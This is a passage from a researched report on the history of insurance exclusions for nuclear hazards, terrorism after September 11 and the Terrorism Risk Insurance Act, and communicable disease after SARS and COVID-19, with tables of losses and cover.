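The liability exclusion was longer because its drafters wanted ordinary insurers to keep the smaller risks. It removed cover for liability from reactors, spent fuel and high-hazard waste, but ordinary policies still covered uranium mines and most users of radioactive isotopes, such as hospitals and factories with isotope gauges. A laboratory that used cobalt as a radiation source could keep its ordinary insurer, while one that used spent reactor fuel needed a pool policy, because a break in the fuel's metal casing could be far more dangerous.

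Companies that processed enriched uranium or plutonium could stay with ordinary insurers if they never had more than 250 grams of uranium-235 or 25 grams of plutonium. The drafters chose amounts well below what a chain reaction would need.

Some property insurers also sold a write-back. For an extra premium, a hospital could insure its building against sudden contamination from its own isotopes, provided it had no reactor or reactor fuel on the premises. Such a spill would not add to an insurer's losses from a reactor accident elsewhere.

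A few kinds of policy never had the exclusion. McClure lists workers' compensation and ocean marine insurance among them. New York never approved the exclusion for car liability insurance, and Massachusetts never approved it for compulsory car liability insurance.

### Committing capacity once

An insurer that had pledged $1 million to a liability pool might also have sold a $5 million policy to the company that made the reactor's valves and a $3 million policy to the plant's builder. One accident could then cost it $9 million, but it would lose only the $1 million pledge if both policies carried the exclusion. Reinsurers faced an even greater risk, because they could have to pay through both the pools and their treaties with many such insurers. Reinsurers supplied about 30% of the pools' liability capacity, and Butler thought the pools could not have raised large sums while members and reinsurers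 still risked paying twice.

The valve maker kept its protection. A reactor's pool policy covered the operator and anyone else who might be liable for an accident, except the US government. This included designers, suppliers and the owner of an aircraft that crashed into the reactor. The first clause of the liability exclusion applied only when the policyholder was also insured by a pool. If the reactor had neither a pool policy nor another form of the protection Price-Anderson required, the valve maker's own policy still covered injuries and damage away from the plant.

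For a large reactor with full cover, the arrangement divided the cost of an accident as follows:

| Loss | Who would bear it in 1958 |
|---|---|
| Claims from the public, first $60 million | Liability pools |
| Claims from the public, next $500 million | Federal government |
| Claims from the public above $560 million | The victims |
| Damage to the reactor, up to $60 million | Property pools |
| Fire damage to a neighbor's house | The house's ordinary fire insurer |

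The pools were just as careful about their own policies. Each liability policy had a single limit for its entire life, and legal costs counted towards it. Suppliers could buy separate pool policies, but these did not increase the most a pool would pay for an accident at one plant. Butler admitted that a supplier with such a policy might have no insurance left after a disaster.

Members also had to pass every reactor risk to the pool. Earlier American pools had let members choose which risks to hand over. Members kept the ones they liked, and those pools lost money.

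### Premiums and losses

The pools had no claims history, so their pricing was largely "flying by the seat of your pants", in Butler's words. They quoted between $30,500 and $364,000 a year for $60 million of liability cover. At the highest price, the first $1 million of cover cost $56,000 and each million of the last $20 million cost $1,400.

Only a catastrophe would have used up those last millions. At the highest probability the AEC's experts had suggested, one in 100,000 a year, the expected loss on each million was $10 a year. The pools charged 140 times that. They reasoned that an insurer should be paid for putting large sums at risk, however remote the danger, and compared their prices with the fees banks charged for keeping a loan available.

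The arrangement was less profitable than those figures suggest. The pools set aside about 70% of liability premiums for claims and agreed to return any unspent money after ten years. From 1957 to 1967, they put nearly $12 million into this fund, and losses and claim expenses came to only $112,000. Customers from 1958 got back about 99% of what the pools had set aside from their premiums.

The property pools fared worse. By 1968, overheated reactor cores had cost them about $1 million at Waltz Mills in Pennsylvania and nearly $2 million at Lagoona Beach in Michigan. Two accidents at a fuel plant in New York State had cost another $550,000. Insurers did not withdraw because of these losses. In 1966, the pools raised their limits to $74 million each for liability and property, and Congress reduced the federal layer to $486 million to keep the total at $560 million.

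Insurers had excluded nuclear hazard from property cover for more than 20 years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was the exclusion's first major test and helped to settle its scope. Many residents left their homes, which raised the question of whether the exclusion applied to burglary or vandalism in an empty house. Several insurers told the trade paper *The National Underwriter* that it did not, because contamination had not directly caused the loss. PropertyCasualty360 concludes that the exclusion was narrower in practice than its drafters may have intended.

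### Whether insurers refused the risk at any price

*Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance* (Paulding, 1967) reports that the study group found nuclear hazards insurable, as long as insurers covered them through pools instead of individually. This finding contradicts the common claim that private insurers would not cover nuclear power at any price. The pools then offered four times as much liability cover as insurers had ever provided to another industry.

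The insurance pools complained that the government was leaving them too little to insure. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set the required cover at $150 per kilowatt of a reactor's heat output, with a minimum of $250,000. Most private reactors were small research machines, so many operators needed no more liability insurance than some people carried on their cars. The pools urged the AEC to require more cover.

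The claim is closer to the truth for the largest losses. Butler accepted that liability insurers could not cover the full potential loss from a nuclear accident, and the industry never opposed federal cover above its own limit. In 1968, a power company also still could not insure the income it would lose if its reactor shut down, and a supplier could not buy liability cover for nuclear damage to the plant itself.

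It is harder to say whether companies would have built reactors with private insurance alone. McClure thought most reactors could not have operated without the federal layer. But the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, told Congress the lack of insurance would not delay its first reactor, although it might deter smaller companies. He expected insurers to find a solution before the plant started up.

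### European insurers and the Paris Convention

European insurers also formed pools from 1956, and removing nuclear risk from ordinary policies was one of their priorities. Radiation could cross borders, and most national markets were too small to provide enough cover without help from foreign insurers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) describes uniform liability rules as essential to that cooperation.

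The insurers lobbied the Organization for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), which was drafting those rules. They wanted one limit for each accident and another for each plant, with the state responsible for losses above those limits. A limit per plant would let an insurer pay for one accident and then decide whether to cover the plant again. Governments preferred a limit per accident, because they might have to pay for a second accident if a plant lost its insurance after the first.

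The insurers won only part of what they wanted. In August 1959 they noted that the OEEC had rejected their proposal, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had put a compromise into its own draft. The Paris Convention of 1960 limited liability for each accident to 15 million units of account, then about $15 million. A country could set a different limit, no lower than 5 million, after considering how much insurance its operators could obtain. The official commentary in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1989) explains that without a limit, operators would have struggled to find cover for the worst accidents.

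The convention also made the operator alone liable in most cases, even if a supplier had caused the accident. American insurers had obtained much the same result by covering suppliers under the operator's policy. For European insurers, the convention's rule meant that one accident would not lead to claims on dozens of suppliers' policies.

Kyrtsis and Rentetzi credit insurers with a crucial role behind the scenes. Much of their evidence comes from insurers' letters in the archives of the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it may exaggerate the insurers' influence. Governments also wanted to limit liability, to encourage companies to invest in nuclear power. The insurers' influence is clearest in the rule that let a country adjust its liability limit to the insurance available.

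### How much insurers knew

US insurers had no claims experience when they acted, but they had plenty of evidence about how bad an accident could be. They had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The study group had read AEC records and inspected government reactors, and WASH-740 had estimated the damage from a worst-case accident before liability insurers began to exclude nuclear hazard.

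They knew much less about the odds. The experts' estimates differed by a factor of 10,000. The only operating record came from government plants, and it was very good. The few accidents at American plants had harmed a small number of workers and no members of the public.

For some years before 1957, fire policies mentioned nuclear energy only in their war exclusions, which dealt with atomic weapons, and left peaceful uses under silent cover. Insurers changed their policies only after private companies had asked for reactor insurance and the pools had asked insurers to put up capital. Fear of the bomb does not explain this timing, because insurers had known since 1945 how destructive nuclear energy could be.

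### Conditions for acting early

Even at the end of 1966, the liability pools insured only seven power reactors, so their engineers could inspect each one and their committees could price each one separately. Insurers also had several years between the law that created the risk and the start of the first large private power reactors, which was expected in about 1960. Insurers have no such interval with AI, because their customers already use it.

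A single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), licensed every reactor. It could give insurers secret information, set safety standards and make insurance a condition of a license. The AEC also made the exclusion easier to write. The drafters took their definitions of nuclear material from the Atomic Energy Act, so that the wording would stay current if the AEC changed those definitions.

The government wanted a private nuclear industry and was willing to pay for losses that insurers could not cover. Its promise helped keep reactors viable, but it cannot have prompted insurers to form their pools, because they did so more than a year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. They may have expected federal help, though, since Congress was already considering bills to provide it in March 1956.

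Coordination among insurers probably mattered most. The liability pool for shareholder-owned insurers invited every such company that the main industry directory listed as writing liability insurance, and asked each member for at least $25,000 per plant. By 1959 it had 141 members, and the pool for mutual insurers had 105. Members of both pools had a direct financial reason to exclude nuclear hazard from their ordinary policies, and reinsurers' treaty exclusions put pressure on insurers outside the pools to do the same.

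Insurers also had little reason to fear that adding the exclusion would lose them customers. Their rivals were adding the same one, and most businesses that might be liable for a reactor accident had cover under the operator's pool policy. Homeowners lost cover for contamination and would have had to claim against the operator instead, but few were likely to choose a fire insurer because it covered contamination.

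## Terrorism: excluded in most US states within months of September 11

US insurers had covered terrorism for years, mostly silently, before they decided to exclude it. Woodall (2002) explains in *Terrorism Insurance - The 2002 Marketplace*, a report for Congress, that most property and liability policies covered terrorism under their general terms, usually without a separate price.

Property policies excluded war, and a few insurers considered using that exclusion to refuse claims from the attacks of September 11, 2001. They soon dropped the idea, according to IRMI. Insurance Journal reported that Minnesota's insurance regulator had threatened to use every available resource against any insurer that tried it.

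Insurers had an earlier warning in February 1993, when a van bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people and cost them roughly half a billion dollars. They changed almost nothing in their policies. Cummins and Lewis found that insurers had treated the attack as an aberration, and the loss was less than a twentieth of what Hurricane Andrew had cost them the year before. Competition probably discouraged exclusions too, since Woodall describes a ten-year soft market before 2001.

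### The London bombings and Pool Re

In Britain, a bomb that cost insurers a similar amount did lead them to withdraw. In April 1992, the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district. Reinsurers then refused to keep covering terrorism against British commercial property. In November, the Association of British Insurers warned that its members would have to exclude it as well.

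The government agreed in December to act as reinsurer of last resort, and insurers set up Pool Re, a jointly owned reinsurer. Members sell terrorism cover to businesses and pass the risk to Pool Re for a premium. If Pool Re runs out of money, the Treasury pays. Insurers had already decided to withdraw when a second large bomb exploded nearby, at Bishopsgate, in April 1993, but the second bomb made the first much harder to dismiss as a freak event.

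The IRA had been bombing London for two decades and was likely to continue, whereas American investigators arrested several of the 1993 World Trade Center bombers within weeks. This probably explains most of the difference between the two markets. British insurers could expect more losses of the same kind, in a district where many expensive buildings stood close together. They had also lost their reinsurance, which American insurers kept until 2001.

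Pool Re made terrorism cover available, but businesses still have to ask for it. Only about 5% of small and medium-sized British companies actively buy it, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re calls time on SME terrorism gap*.

### The September 11 loss

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, 2026). That was about $33 billion at the time, and reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds of it. Property, aviation, liability, life and workers' compensation insurers all faced claims at once.

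Insurers chose their new terms before anyone knew the total loss. Early estimates ranged from $30 billion to $70 billion, and GAO was still using a figure of about $50 billion in February 2002. Insurers therefore believed at the time that they might have lost twice as much as they had.

Woodall reports that about 70% of annual reinsurance treaties were due to expire on January 1, 2002. GAO could not confirm that figure, but its industry sources agreed that most treaties expired then. Most of the treaties renewed that day carried the terrorism exclusions that reinsurers had announced in the autumn, so the adoption date for reinsurance was January 1, sixteen weeks after the attacks.

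### How regulators narrowed the exclusion

Insurers needed state approval, so they could not follow as quickly. ISO filed an exclusion on behalf of 200 groups of insurers on November 8, according to ISO (2001), though IRMI dates the filing to mid-November.

The first draft of the exclusion covered terrorist damage of any size and defined terrorism very broadly. IRMI points out that it would have applied if a member of one political party had thrown a brick through the window of another party's office. Some state regulators worried that insurers could use it to refuse claims from victims of hate crimes.

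Insurers were also asking Congress to share future losses. The House of Representatives passed a bill on November 29 that would have lent them money after an attack, but the Senate adjourned on December 20 without passing one. The next day, the NAIC, the state regulators' association, recommended that states approve a narrower exclusion that ISO had worked out with regulators.

The new version applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage or, in liability policies, killed or seriously injured 50 or more people. No minimum applied to nuclear terrorism or to attacks meant to release biological or chemical agents.

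The $25 million threshold applied to all insurers' combined losses from an attack, and related attacks within 72 hours counted as one. Once the total passed $25 million, the exclusion removed all cover. If a bomb did $40,000 of damage to a café, the café's insurer would pay if insured damage across the city came to $24 million, but would owe nothing if it came to $26 million.

Regulators chose the $25 million figure to protect the weakest insurers. NAIC officials told GAO that a loss of that size would threaten the solvency of any one of 886 companies, about 44% of those selling commercial policies. They were assuming that a single insurer would bear the whole loss. Large insurers received the same exclusion, though they could easily have paid $25 million.

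### Approvals and refusals

States approved the revised exclusion quickly. NAIC (2002) counted 35 approvals by the end of the first week of January and 47 by January 17, including the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Washington State's regulator had disallowed terrorism exclusions in October but accepted ISO's on December 26. ISO also let insurers that did not subscribe to its forms use the wording free of charge.

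California and New York refused. California's regulator thought that the thresholds were too low, that the 72-hour rule was potentially unfair, and that the wording might reduce competition. It also objected to excluding biological and chemical attacks regardless of their size. New York objected mainly to the $25 million threshold, because damage to a single Manhattan office building could exceed it.

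An insurers' trade association warned that companies might leave New York altogether, according to Canadian Underwriter's *New York’s decision on terror exclusions presents coverage withdrawal* (2002). Florida, Georgia and Texas were still considering the exclusion in late February. Together with California and New York, they accounted for more than 35% of the US commercial insurance market.

The refusals protected fewer businesses than that share suggests, because all five states exempted large, sophisticated buyers from their rules on policy wording. According to Insurance Journal, most insurers of large companies had started excluding terrorism by mid-December, before most states had approved any exclusions.

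Older laws limited the withdrawal even where regulators had approved it. In 29 states, a property policy had to cover fire whatever caused it. If a bomb started a fire in one of those states, the insurer could refuse to pay for the blast damage and for income the business lost because of the fire, but not for the fire damage itself. This was a large exception, because fire had caused a substantial part of the damage at the World Trade Center.

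Workers' compensation insurers, which pay employees injured at work, could not exclude terrorism because state law sets the benefits they must pay, regardless of the cause of injury. Industry sources told GAO that workers' compensation claims would make up about 10% of the World Trade Center losses. Regulators refused most terrorism exclusions in home and car insurance, saying that the market could stay competitive without them and that such exclusions might break state law.

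### Who lost cover

The NAIC reported in February 2002 that nearly all policies for Fortune 1000 companies excluded terrorism. Exclusions were common but far from universal among medium-sized businesses, and most small businesses still had cover. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) states that terrorism insurance "all but disappeared" after the attacks, which is accurate for reinsurance and for the largest companies but too strong for the market as a whole.

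NAIC had an interest in showing that state regulation was working, but GAO described much the same pattern in its testimony that month. GAO found that reinsurers had withdrawn fastest and that large businesses and likely targets had been among the first to lose cover. Insurers were still exposed on policies that had not come up for renewal, and GAO warned that another attack could bankrupt some otherwise healthy companies.

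GAO collected examples from property owners and brokers, most of whom insisted on anonymity:

| Customer | Earlier cover, including terrorism | Offer after September 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of prominent city offices | $1 billion | One quote for terrorism cover, with a maximum of $25 million |
| Owner of New York offices | $500 million | $100 million including terrorism, at twice the old price |
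| East Coast developer | $300 million per property for $1 million a year | $300 million without terrorism for $5 million, plus $75 million of terrorism cover for $1.125 million |
| Owner of an East Coast office building | $80 million for $60,000 a year | Terrorism cover for $800,000, with a limit far below what the lender required |

The New York owner would have paid ten times as much for each dollar of cover. Mortgages made the problem worse, because lenders usually required borrowers to insure their buildings against all major risks. One lender bought a $100 million terrorism policy for a Midwestern shopping mall and demanded that the owners repay the $750,000 premium. The owners got a court order to stop the lender. A New York builder could not get a loan for a 30-story apartment block because no insurer would cover the building against terrorism at any price.

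These cases show that some businesses were in serious trouble, but not how many. GAO could not confirm every account. In January, Woodall had found that banks were still lending to most customers without terrorism insurance, sometimes for a higher fee, and that the economic disruption predicted by insurers had not occurred.

### Changed beliefs and lost capital

Reinsurers bore most of the September 11 loss and withdrew first, which is what either changed beliefs or lost capital would produce.

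By mid-December 2001, reinsurers had raised about $25 billion in new capital, according to Standard & Poor's figures cited by Woodall. Their share of the September 11 loss eventually came to about $22 billion in the money of the time. Even on GAO's higher estimate, the new capital replaced three-quarters of what they had lost. Yet most reinsurance treaties still excluded terrorism on January 1, 2002.

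About $6.5 billion of the new capital went to newly founded companies, which had no claims from the attacks to pay. If a shortage of capital had been the only obstacle, they could have sold terrorism reinsurance at very high prices, but GAO found in February that reinsurers were selling little of it.

The rest of the market also suggests that changed beliefs mattered more than lost capital. A shortage of capital should make every kind of cover scarcer, but insurers were still willing to sell ordinary fire and liability cover at higher prices. Before the attacks, forecasters had expected most commercial insurance prices to rise by 10% to 15% in 2002. Afterwards, the average increase was about 30%. Lost capital may account for part of this increase, although the NAIC pointed out that poor investment returns and years of underpricing also contributed.

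The NAIC's review of the insurers and reinsurers responsible for more than 90% of the estimated losses also concluded that the industry could manage them, but insurers feared a second attack. The capital they had already lost made that fear more reasonable, because an insurer that could survive one such loss might not survive two.

The attacks probably changed insurers' beliefs about the size of a possible loss as much as their beliefs about its likelihood. Workers' compensation insurers began to look at how many employees a customer had at one site and how close the site was to a likely target. They could have done this before, but they had not thought about a single event at an office tower causing thousands of injury claims.

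This evidence separates the two effects less cleanly than Froot and O'Connell's work on hurricanes and earthquakes. The volatility that Cummins and Lewis measured in insurers' shares may reflect uncertainty about the September 11 claims as well as about future attacks. Insurers also had a reason to exaggerate when they called terrorism uninsurable, because they were asking Congress for help. By February, large companies could buy up to about $300 million of separate terrorism cover, though it was expensive.

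### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which canceled terrorism exclusions in existing commercial policies, as far as they applied to attacks covered by the Act, and overrode state approvals of those exclusions. It also required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. ISO (2002) noted that an insurer could restore the exclusion if the customer declined the cover in writing or did not pay for it.

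The Act did not set a price for terrorism cover, but the cover could not differ materially from the policy's cover for other causes of loss. At first the Act applied only to attacks carried out on behalf of foreign people or interests. Congress added domestic terrorism in 2007.

In return, the government promised to pay part of insurers' losses. Under the current terms, the Treasury pays only if it certifies an attack as terrorism and total insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the types of insurance the program covers. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, and the program covers no more than $100 billion of losses a year.

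Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and owes $700 million in claims from an attack. Its deductible is $200 million. The Treasury pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, so the insurer bears $300 million in total.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the government must later use a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums to recover much of what it pays. For 2025, the industry was ultimately expected to bear about $53.3 billion of losses, or the whole loss if it was smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) explains that if insurers' own share falls short of that amount, the Treasury must collect 140% of the federal payments that make up the difference. If an attack cost $30 billion and the government paid $10 billion of it, the surcharge would have to raise $14 billion.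 For all but the largest attacks, the program works like an expensive loan that lets insurers spread their losses over several years.

Insurers had to offer terrorism cover, but many customers turned it down. In 2003, only 27% of policies included it, according to Treasury surveys. The share without cover may have been higher than before the Act, when many small businesses still had silent cover. Because many customers had chosen to go without cover, the date when exclusion became standard is less certain for insurance policies than for treaties. It came within months for the largest companies, and no later than 2003 for policies as a whole.

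Take-up reached about 60% of policies in 2006. The Federal Insurance Office, which collects data from insurers every year, now measures it in several ways, leaving out workers' compensation, where cover is compulsory:

| Share with terrorism cover | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 79% | 76% |
| Premiums | 58% | 56% |
| Property insurance limits | 51% | 41% |
| Liability insurance limits | 59% | 77% |

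Counting policies gives small and large properties equal weight. Measured by property limits, less than half of the insured value had terrorism cover in 2025. Price does not seem to be the main reason so much value lacks cover. When insurers charge separately for terrorism cover within a broader policy, it usually costs less than 3% of the total premium. In about 31% of the market, they charge nothing extra.

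Customers can have terrorism cover and still be uninsured for the worst attacks. If an ordinary policy excludes nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological damage, the insurer can exclude it from the terrorism cover too.

Congress intended the program to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built enough capacity to cover terrorism themselves, but has since renewed it four times. Insurers now have far more capital than in 2001, yet the Congressional Research Service sees little progress towards a private replacement. This is further evidence that lost capital was not the main obstacle, although insurers also have little reason to replace federal protection that charges them nothing upfront.

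Some insurers sell terrorism policies outside the program. These brought in about $212 million in 2025, a quarter of the premiums for standalone terrorism policies. So some private cover would probably survive without the government, but nobody knows how much. The Treasury has never certified an attack under the Act, so no insurer has made a claim on the program.

The program expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it until 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension to the same year by unanimous consent in September. The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. As of October, the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

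If the program lapsed, insurers could withdraw cover faster than they did in 2001, because those whose policies already contain an exclusion triggered by a lapse would not have to wait for renewal. Congress let the program expire for 12 days at the end of 2014. Senators supporting the current extension say that exclusions insurers had already filed with the states then took effect automatically, without notice to customers (Office of Senator Crapo, *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*). The senators were arguing for their own bill and may have overstated how many customers lost cover.

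## Communicable disease: excluded in part after SARS and generally after COVID-19

US insurers acted in anticipation, excluding viruses from most of their business property policies before any outbreak had cost them much. Withdrawal was loss-driven among insurers of live events and many insurers of British businesses, which kept covering disease until COVID-19 cost them billions.

Most of the disputed cover was for business interruption, which replaces income a business loses when it cannot trade normally. Standard cover pays only if physical damage, such as a fire, causes the interruption. Some policies have an extension that pays if the authorities close the business because of an infectious disease nearby.

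### The SARS claims of 2003

SARS, a respiratory disease that emerged in southern China, infected about 8,000 people. In early April 2003, US insurers had seen no immediate effect on claims, according to PropertyCasualty360's *No SARS Claims Seen By U.S. P-C Insurers* (2003). But several Hong Kong hotel groups had insurance extensions covering disease and lost many of their guests.

Mandarin Oriental (2003) announced a $16 million settlement with its insurers. The owner of the Peninsula hotels recovered HK$95 million (about $12 million), according to Hotel Online's *Strong Rebound in Hotel Performance During Second Half of 2003* (2004). Hotels and developers in the New World group claimed HK$300 million, and the group sued for the rest after their insurers had paid half (about $19 million).

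The New World policies covered closure caused by a "notifiable" disease within 25 miles. According to the legal blog InsureReinsure, the judge ruled that cover began on March 27, when Hong Kong made reporting SARS compulsory, although an infected visitor had checked into a local hotel in February. The five weeks in between were worth tens of millions of Hong Kong dollars in claims.

Together these insurers paid about $47 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Unlike American insurers after the bombing, they cut back at once. Mandarin Oriental could not renew the same scope of cover on July 1, 2003. An insurance executive told the South China Morning Post, for *Insurers may not cover business losses related to Hong Kong’s shutdown orders*, that some insurers had only tightened the conditions of disease cover or lowered their limits. A financial planner's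 claim in the same article that every insurer and reinsurer had withdrawn the cover is therefore probably too strong.

Event cancellation insurers moved even sooner. Their policies cover cancellation for almost any cause beyond the organizer's control, including an epidemic unless it is excluded. By mid-April, every event cancellation insurer that one Aon broker used was excluding SARS, according to PropertyCasualty360's *SARS Excluded From Event Policies* (2003). But organizers often bought cover a year ahead, so many existing policies still covered SARS. The broker expected exclusions to spread to other kinds of insurance, because September 11 had made underwriters nervous that a single cause could produce many losses.

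### ISO's virus exclusion

In July 2006, ISO filed exclusion CP 01 40 for commercial property policies, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2007. The exclusion removed cover for loss caused by any virus, bacterium or other microorganism that can make people ill. It applied to lost income and closure orders as well as property damage. ISO also wrote a version for the package policies that small businesses buy.

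Podoshen (2006), in *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus*, gave ISO's reasons for the exclusion. A virus on a building's surfaces could lead to claims for cleaning and lost income, and the insurer and policyholder might disagree about whether the building had suffered property damage. Insurers could point to their existing pollution exclusion, which mentioned contaminants, but some courts read pollution exclusions narrowly. ISO told regulators that property policies had "not been a source of recovery" for this kind of loss, but that a pandemic might bring attempts to extend their cover.

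The American Association of Insurance Services, a smaller drafting body, filed a similar exclusion that November. Insurance Journal reported that the association was responding to the possibility of an avian flu pandemic.

ISO's statement about past claims is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong payments, though those hotels had specifically bought disease cover, and their policies did not use ISO's American forms. After 2020, policyholders argued in court that ISO had misled regulators by presenting a reduction in cover as a clarification. Most judges who considered the argument rejected it.

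Most insurers adopted such an exclusion. In 2020, the NAIC collected data on nearly 8 million policies with business interruption cover. About 83% excluded viruses or disease, and 98% required physical loss. The exclusion had therefore reached half of all policies before the pandemic, although nobody seems to have recorded the year.

This does not fit well with the idea that insurers stay silent about a thinly spread peril until a large loss forces them to act. No such loss had occurred in the United States, and there is no sign that reinsurers demanded the exclusion. Insurers most likely added it because it would lose them almost no business. They already believed that a virus did not cause physical loss, and few customers thought they were paying for pandemic cover. The hypothetical insurer that would have lost $6 million a year by being the only one to exclude a peril would have lost almost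 nothing here, so even a small chance of a pandemic made the exclusion worthwhile.

### Policies that still covered disease in 2020

The American withdrawal was incomplete. ISO's virus exclusion for small businesses applied only to the property section of the policy. *Using CCLT data in the fight over immunity legislation* (Baker, 2020) reports early research by John Witt and Josh Czaczkes at Yale, who found that most liability policies had no virus exclusion.

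Some property insurers had also left out the virus exclusion. *Restaurants are suing insurance companies over unpaid claims* (Carman, 2020) describes a group of restaurants in Washington, D.C., whose policies from Erie Insurance Exchange had no such exclusion, according to their lawyers.

Event organizers bought policies to protect against the unexpected, so an insurer that excluded all disease would have had less to sell. Many insurers excluded particular outbreaks and offered wider disease cover for an extra premium. The organizers of the Wimbledon tennis tournament reportedly paid about $2 million a year for pandemic cover after SARS and expected a payout of about $141 million when they canceled the 2020 tournament.

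Many British businesses had disease extensions much like those that had cost Hong Kong's insurers money. A typical clause covered interruption caused by a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers were presumably thinking of outbreaks of food poisoning or Legionnaires' disease, which might close a hotel or a few streets. But COVID-19 also became a notifiable disease, and policies across the country contained the same clause.

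Even in late February 2020, insurers expected only small losses from COVID-19. The corporate insurance arm of Allianz told Fortune (2020) that its losses would not exceed "a low double-digit million Euro amount". It based this estimate on SARS and the Zika virus, neither of which had led governments to close most of the world's shops and restaurants, as COVID-19 later did.

### The insured loss

Early forecasts were far too high. In May 2020, Lloyd's predicted $107 billion of underwriting losses for that year (*COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry*, 2020). Later estimates relied more on what insurers had reported. Reinsurance News added up company figures in *COVID-19 insurer & reinsurer loss reports* (2021), Meckbach (2021) gave an estimate from the rating agency A.M. Best, and Gallin reported the broker Howden's total in *COVID-19 the third costliest catastrophe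 event for re/insurers, says Howden* (2022).

| Date of estimate | What it counted | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Lloyd's forecast for 2020, excluding life insurance | $107bn |
| June 2021 | Losses and reserves that companies had reported | $37.4bn |
| August 2021 | A.M. Best's estimate | About $40bn |
| January 2022 | Howden's total to the end of September 2021, including life insurance | About $44bn |

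By Howden's figures, only September 11 and Hurricane Katrina had cost insurers more than COVID-19. Property and casualty insurers bore about 90% of the 2020 loss, mainly through event cancellation and business interruption. At Lloyd's, event cancellation made up 31% of expected payments, slightly more than property cover.

The economic loss was about a hundred times larger. The Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, put the world's lost output in 2020 at $4.5 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *It Would Take P/C Insurers 150 Years to Pay COVID-19 Business Interruption* (2020). Insurers collected about $30 billion a year in business interruption premiums, so covering all the lost output would have taken 150 years of those premiums.

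### The second withdrawal

The LMA began publishing model exclusions for disease in March 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The first, LMA5391, was for personal accident and travel policies and named COVID-19 and the virus that causes it. Later clauses usually excluded communicable disease in general. By July 6 the LMA had published 18 clauses, which it listed in *Contingency Coronavirus and Communicable Disease Exclusions* (Lloyd's Market Association, 2020).

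| Clause | Published | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| LMA5391 | March 2020 | Personal accident and travel |
| LMA5393 | March 25 | Property policies |
| LMA5394 | March 30 | Property reinsurance treaties |
| LMA5502 and LMA5503 | By May 18 | Property treaties, with a narrower exclusion |
| LMA5508 | July 6 | Event cancellation |

The first treaty clause excluded disease so broadly that it could also affect fire claims. If a restaurant closed because of an outbreak and burned down while nobody was there to notice the fire, a reinsurer might argue that the loss arose from disease, leaving the restaurant's insurer to pay the whole claim. The narrower clauses addressed this problem. LMA5503, for example, kept cover for physical damage from fire and other listed perils. Reinsurers and insurers spent much of the second half of 2020 negotiating how far the exclusion should reach.

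Most treaties renewed on January 1, 2021. According to the broker Guy Carpenter, as reported by Insurance Journal, disease exclusions came up at every property renewal worldwide, and reinsurers and their investors insisted on one in most cases. The exclusions therefore entered property treaties about nine months after the date of the wording. Liability treaties varied more, and the longest discussions were about workers' compensation and nursing homes.

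Reinsurers excluded disease because an outbreak could affect every country at once and also reduce the value of their investments. Lloyd's had predicted $96 billion of investment losses on top of the claims. Lost capital cannot explain the withdrawal. Guy Carpenter and A.M. Best put reinsurers' capital at $397 billion at the end of 2020, up slightly from a year earlier, and property reinsurance was easy to buy at moderately higher prices. The evidence that reinsurers changed their beliefs about the risk is therefore clearer here than after September 11, when they had lost far more of their capital.

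Property and casualty insurers' losses from COVID-19 fell from more than $30 billion in 2020 to $1.2 billion in the first nine months of 2021, according to Howden. They fell partly because of the new exclusions and partly because many customers had already claimed the full amount their policies allowed.

The new terms did not change treaties that reinsurers had sold before the pandemic. In February 2024, London's High Court upheld arbitration rulings that the outbreak was a "catastrophe" under such treaties (Simpson Thacher, 2024). Reinsurers had to share the business interruption losses of the insurers they had covered.

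### How much the exclusion helped in American courts

The University of Pennsylvania's Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker had counted about 2,100 lawsuits by mid-December 2021, nearly all of them over lost business income. Insurers had won more than 95% of the 570 federal rulings on whether to dismiss a case, and more than 76% of the 176 state rulings.

Those totals combine policies with and without a virus exclusion, but the exclusion alone cannot explain insurers' record in federal court. Insurers lost at most 28 of the 570 rulings. If a quarter of the rulings, or about 142, concerned policies without the exclusion, insurers would have won about 80% of those cases even if all 28 losses were among them.

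Insurers won mainly because courts required physical loss or damage. Hinshaw's *Where We Stand* recounts an early case in which the judge told a magazine publisher in New York that the virus "damages lungs. It does not damage printing presses". The Washington restaurants lost in August 2020, although Erie's policies had no virus exclusion. The court held that the mayor's closure orders had not physically changed their premises.

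Knutsen and Stempel (2021), in *Infected Judgment*, dispute this reading of the policies. They argue that insurers campaigned against the claims before most had reached court, and that too many judges then rejected them as a matter of law without hearing evidence. Their objection has some force, because before 2020 a few courts had found physical loss when ammonia or fumes made an undamaged building unusable, and ISO itself had warned in 2006 that the point might be disputed.

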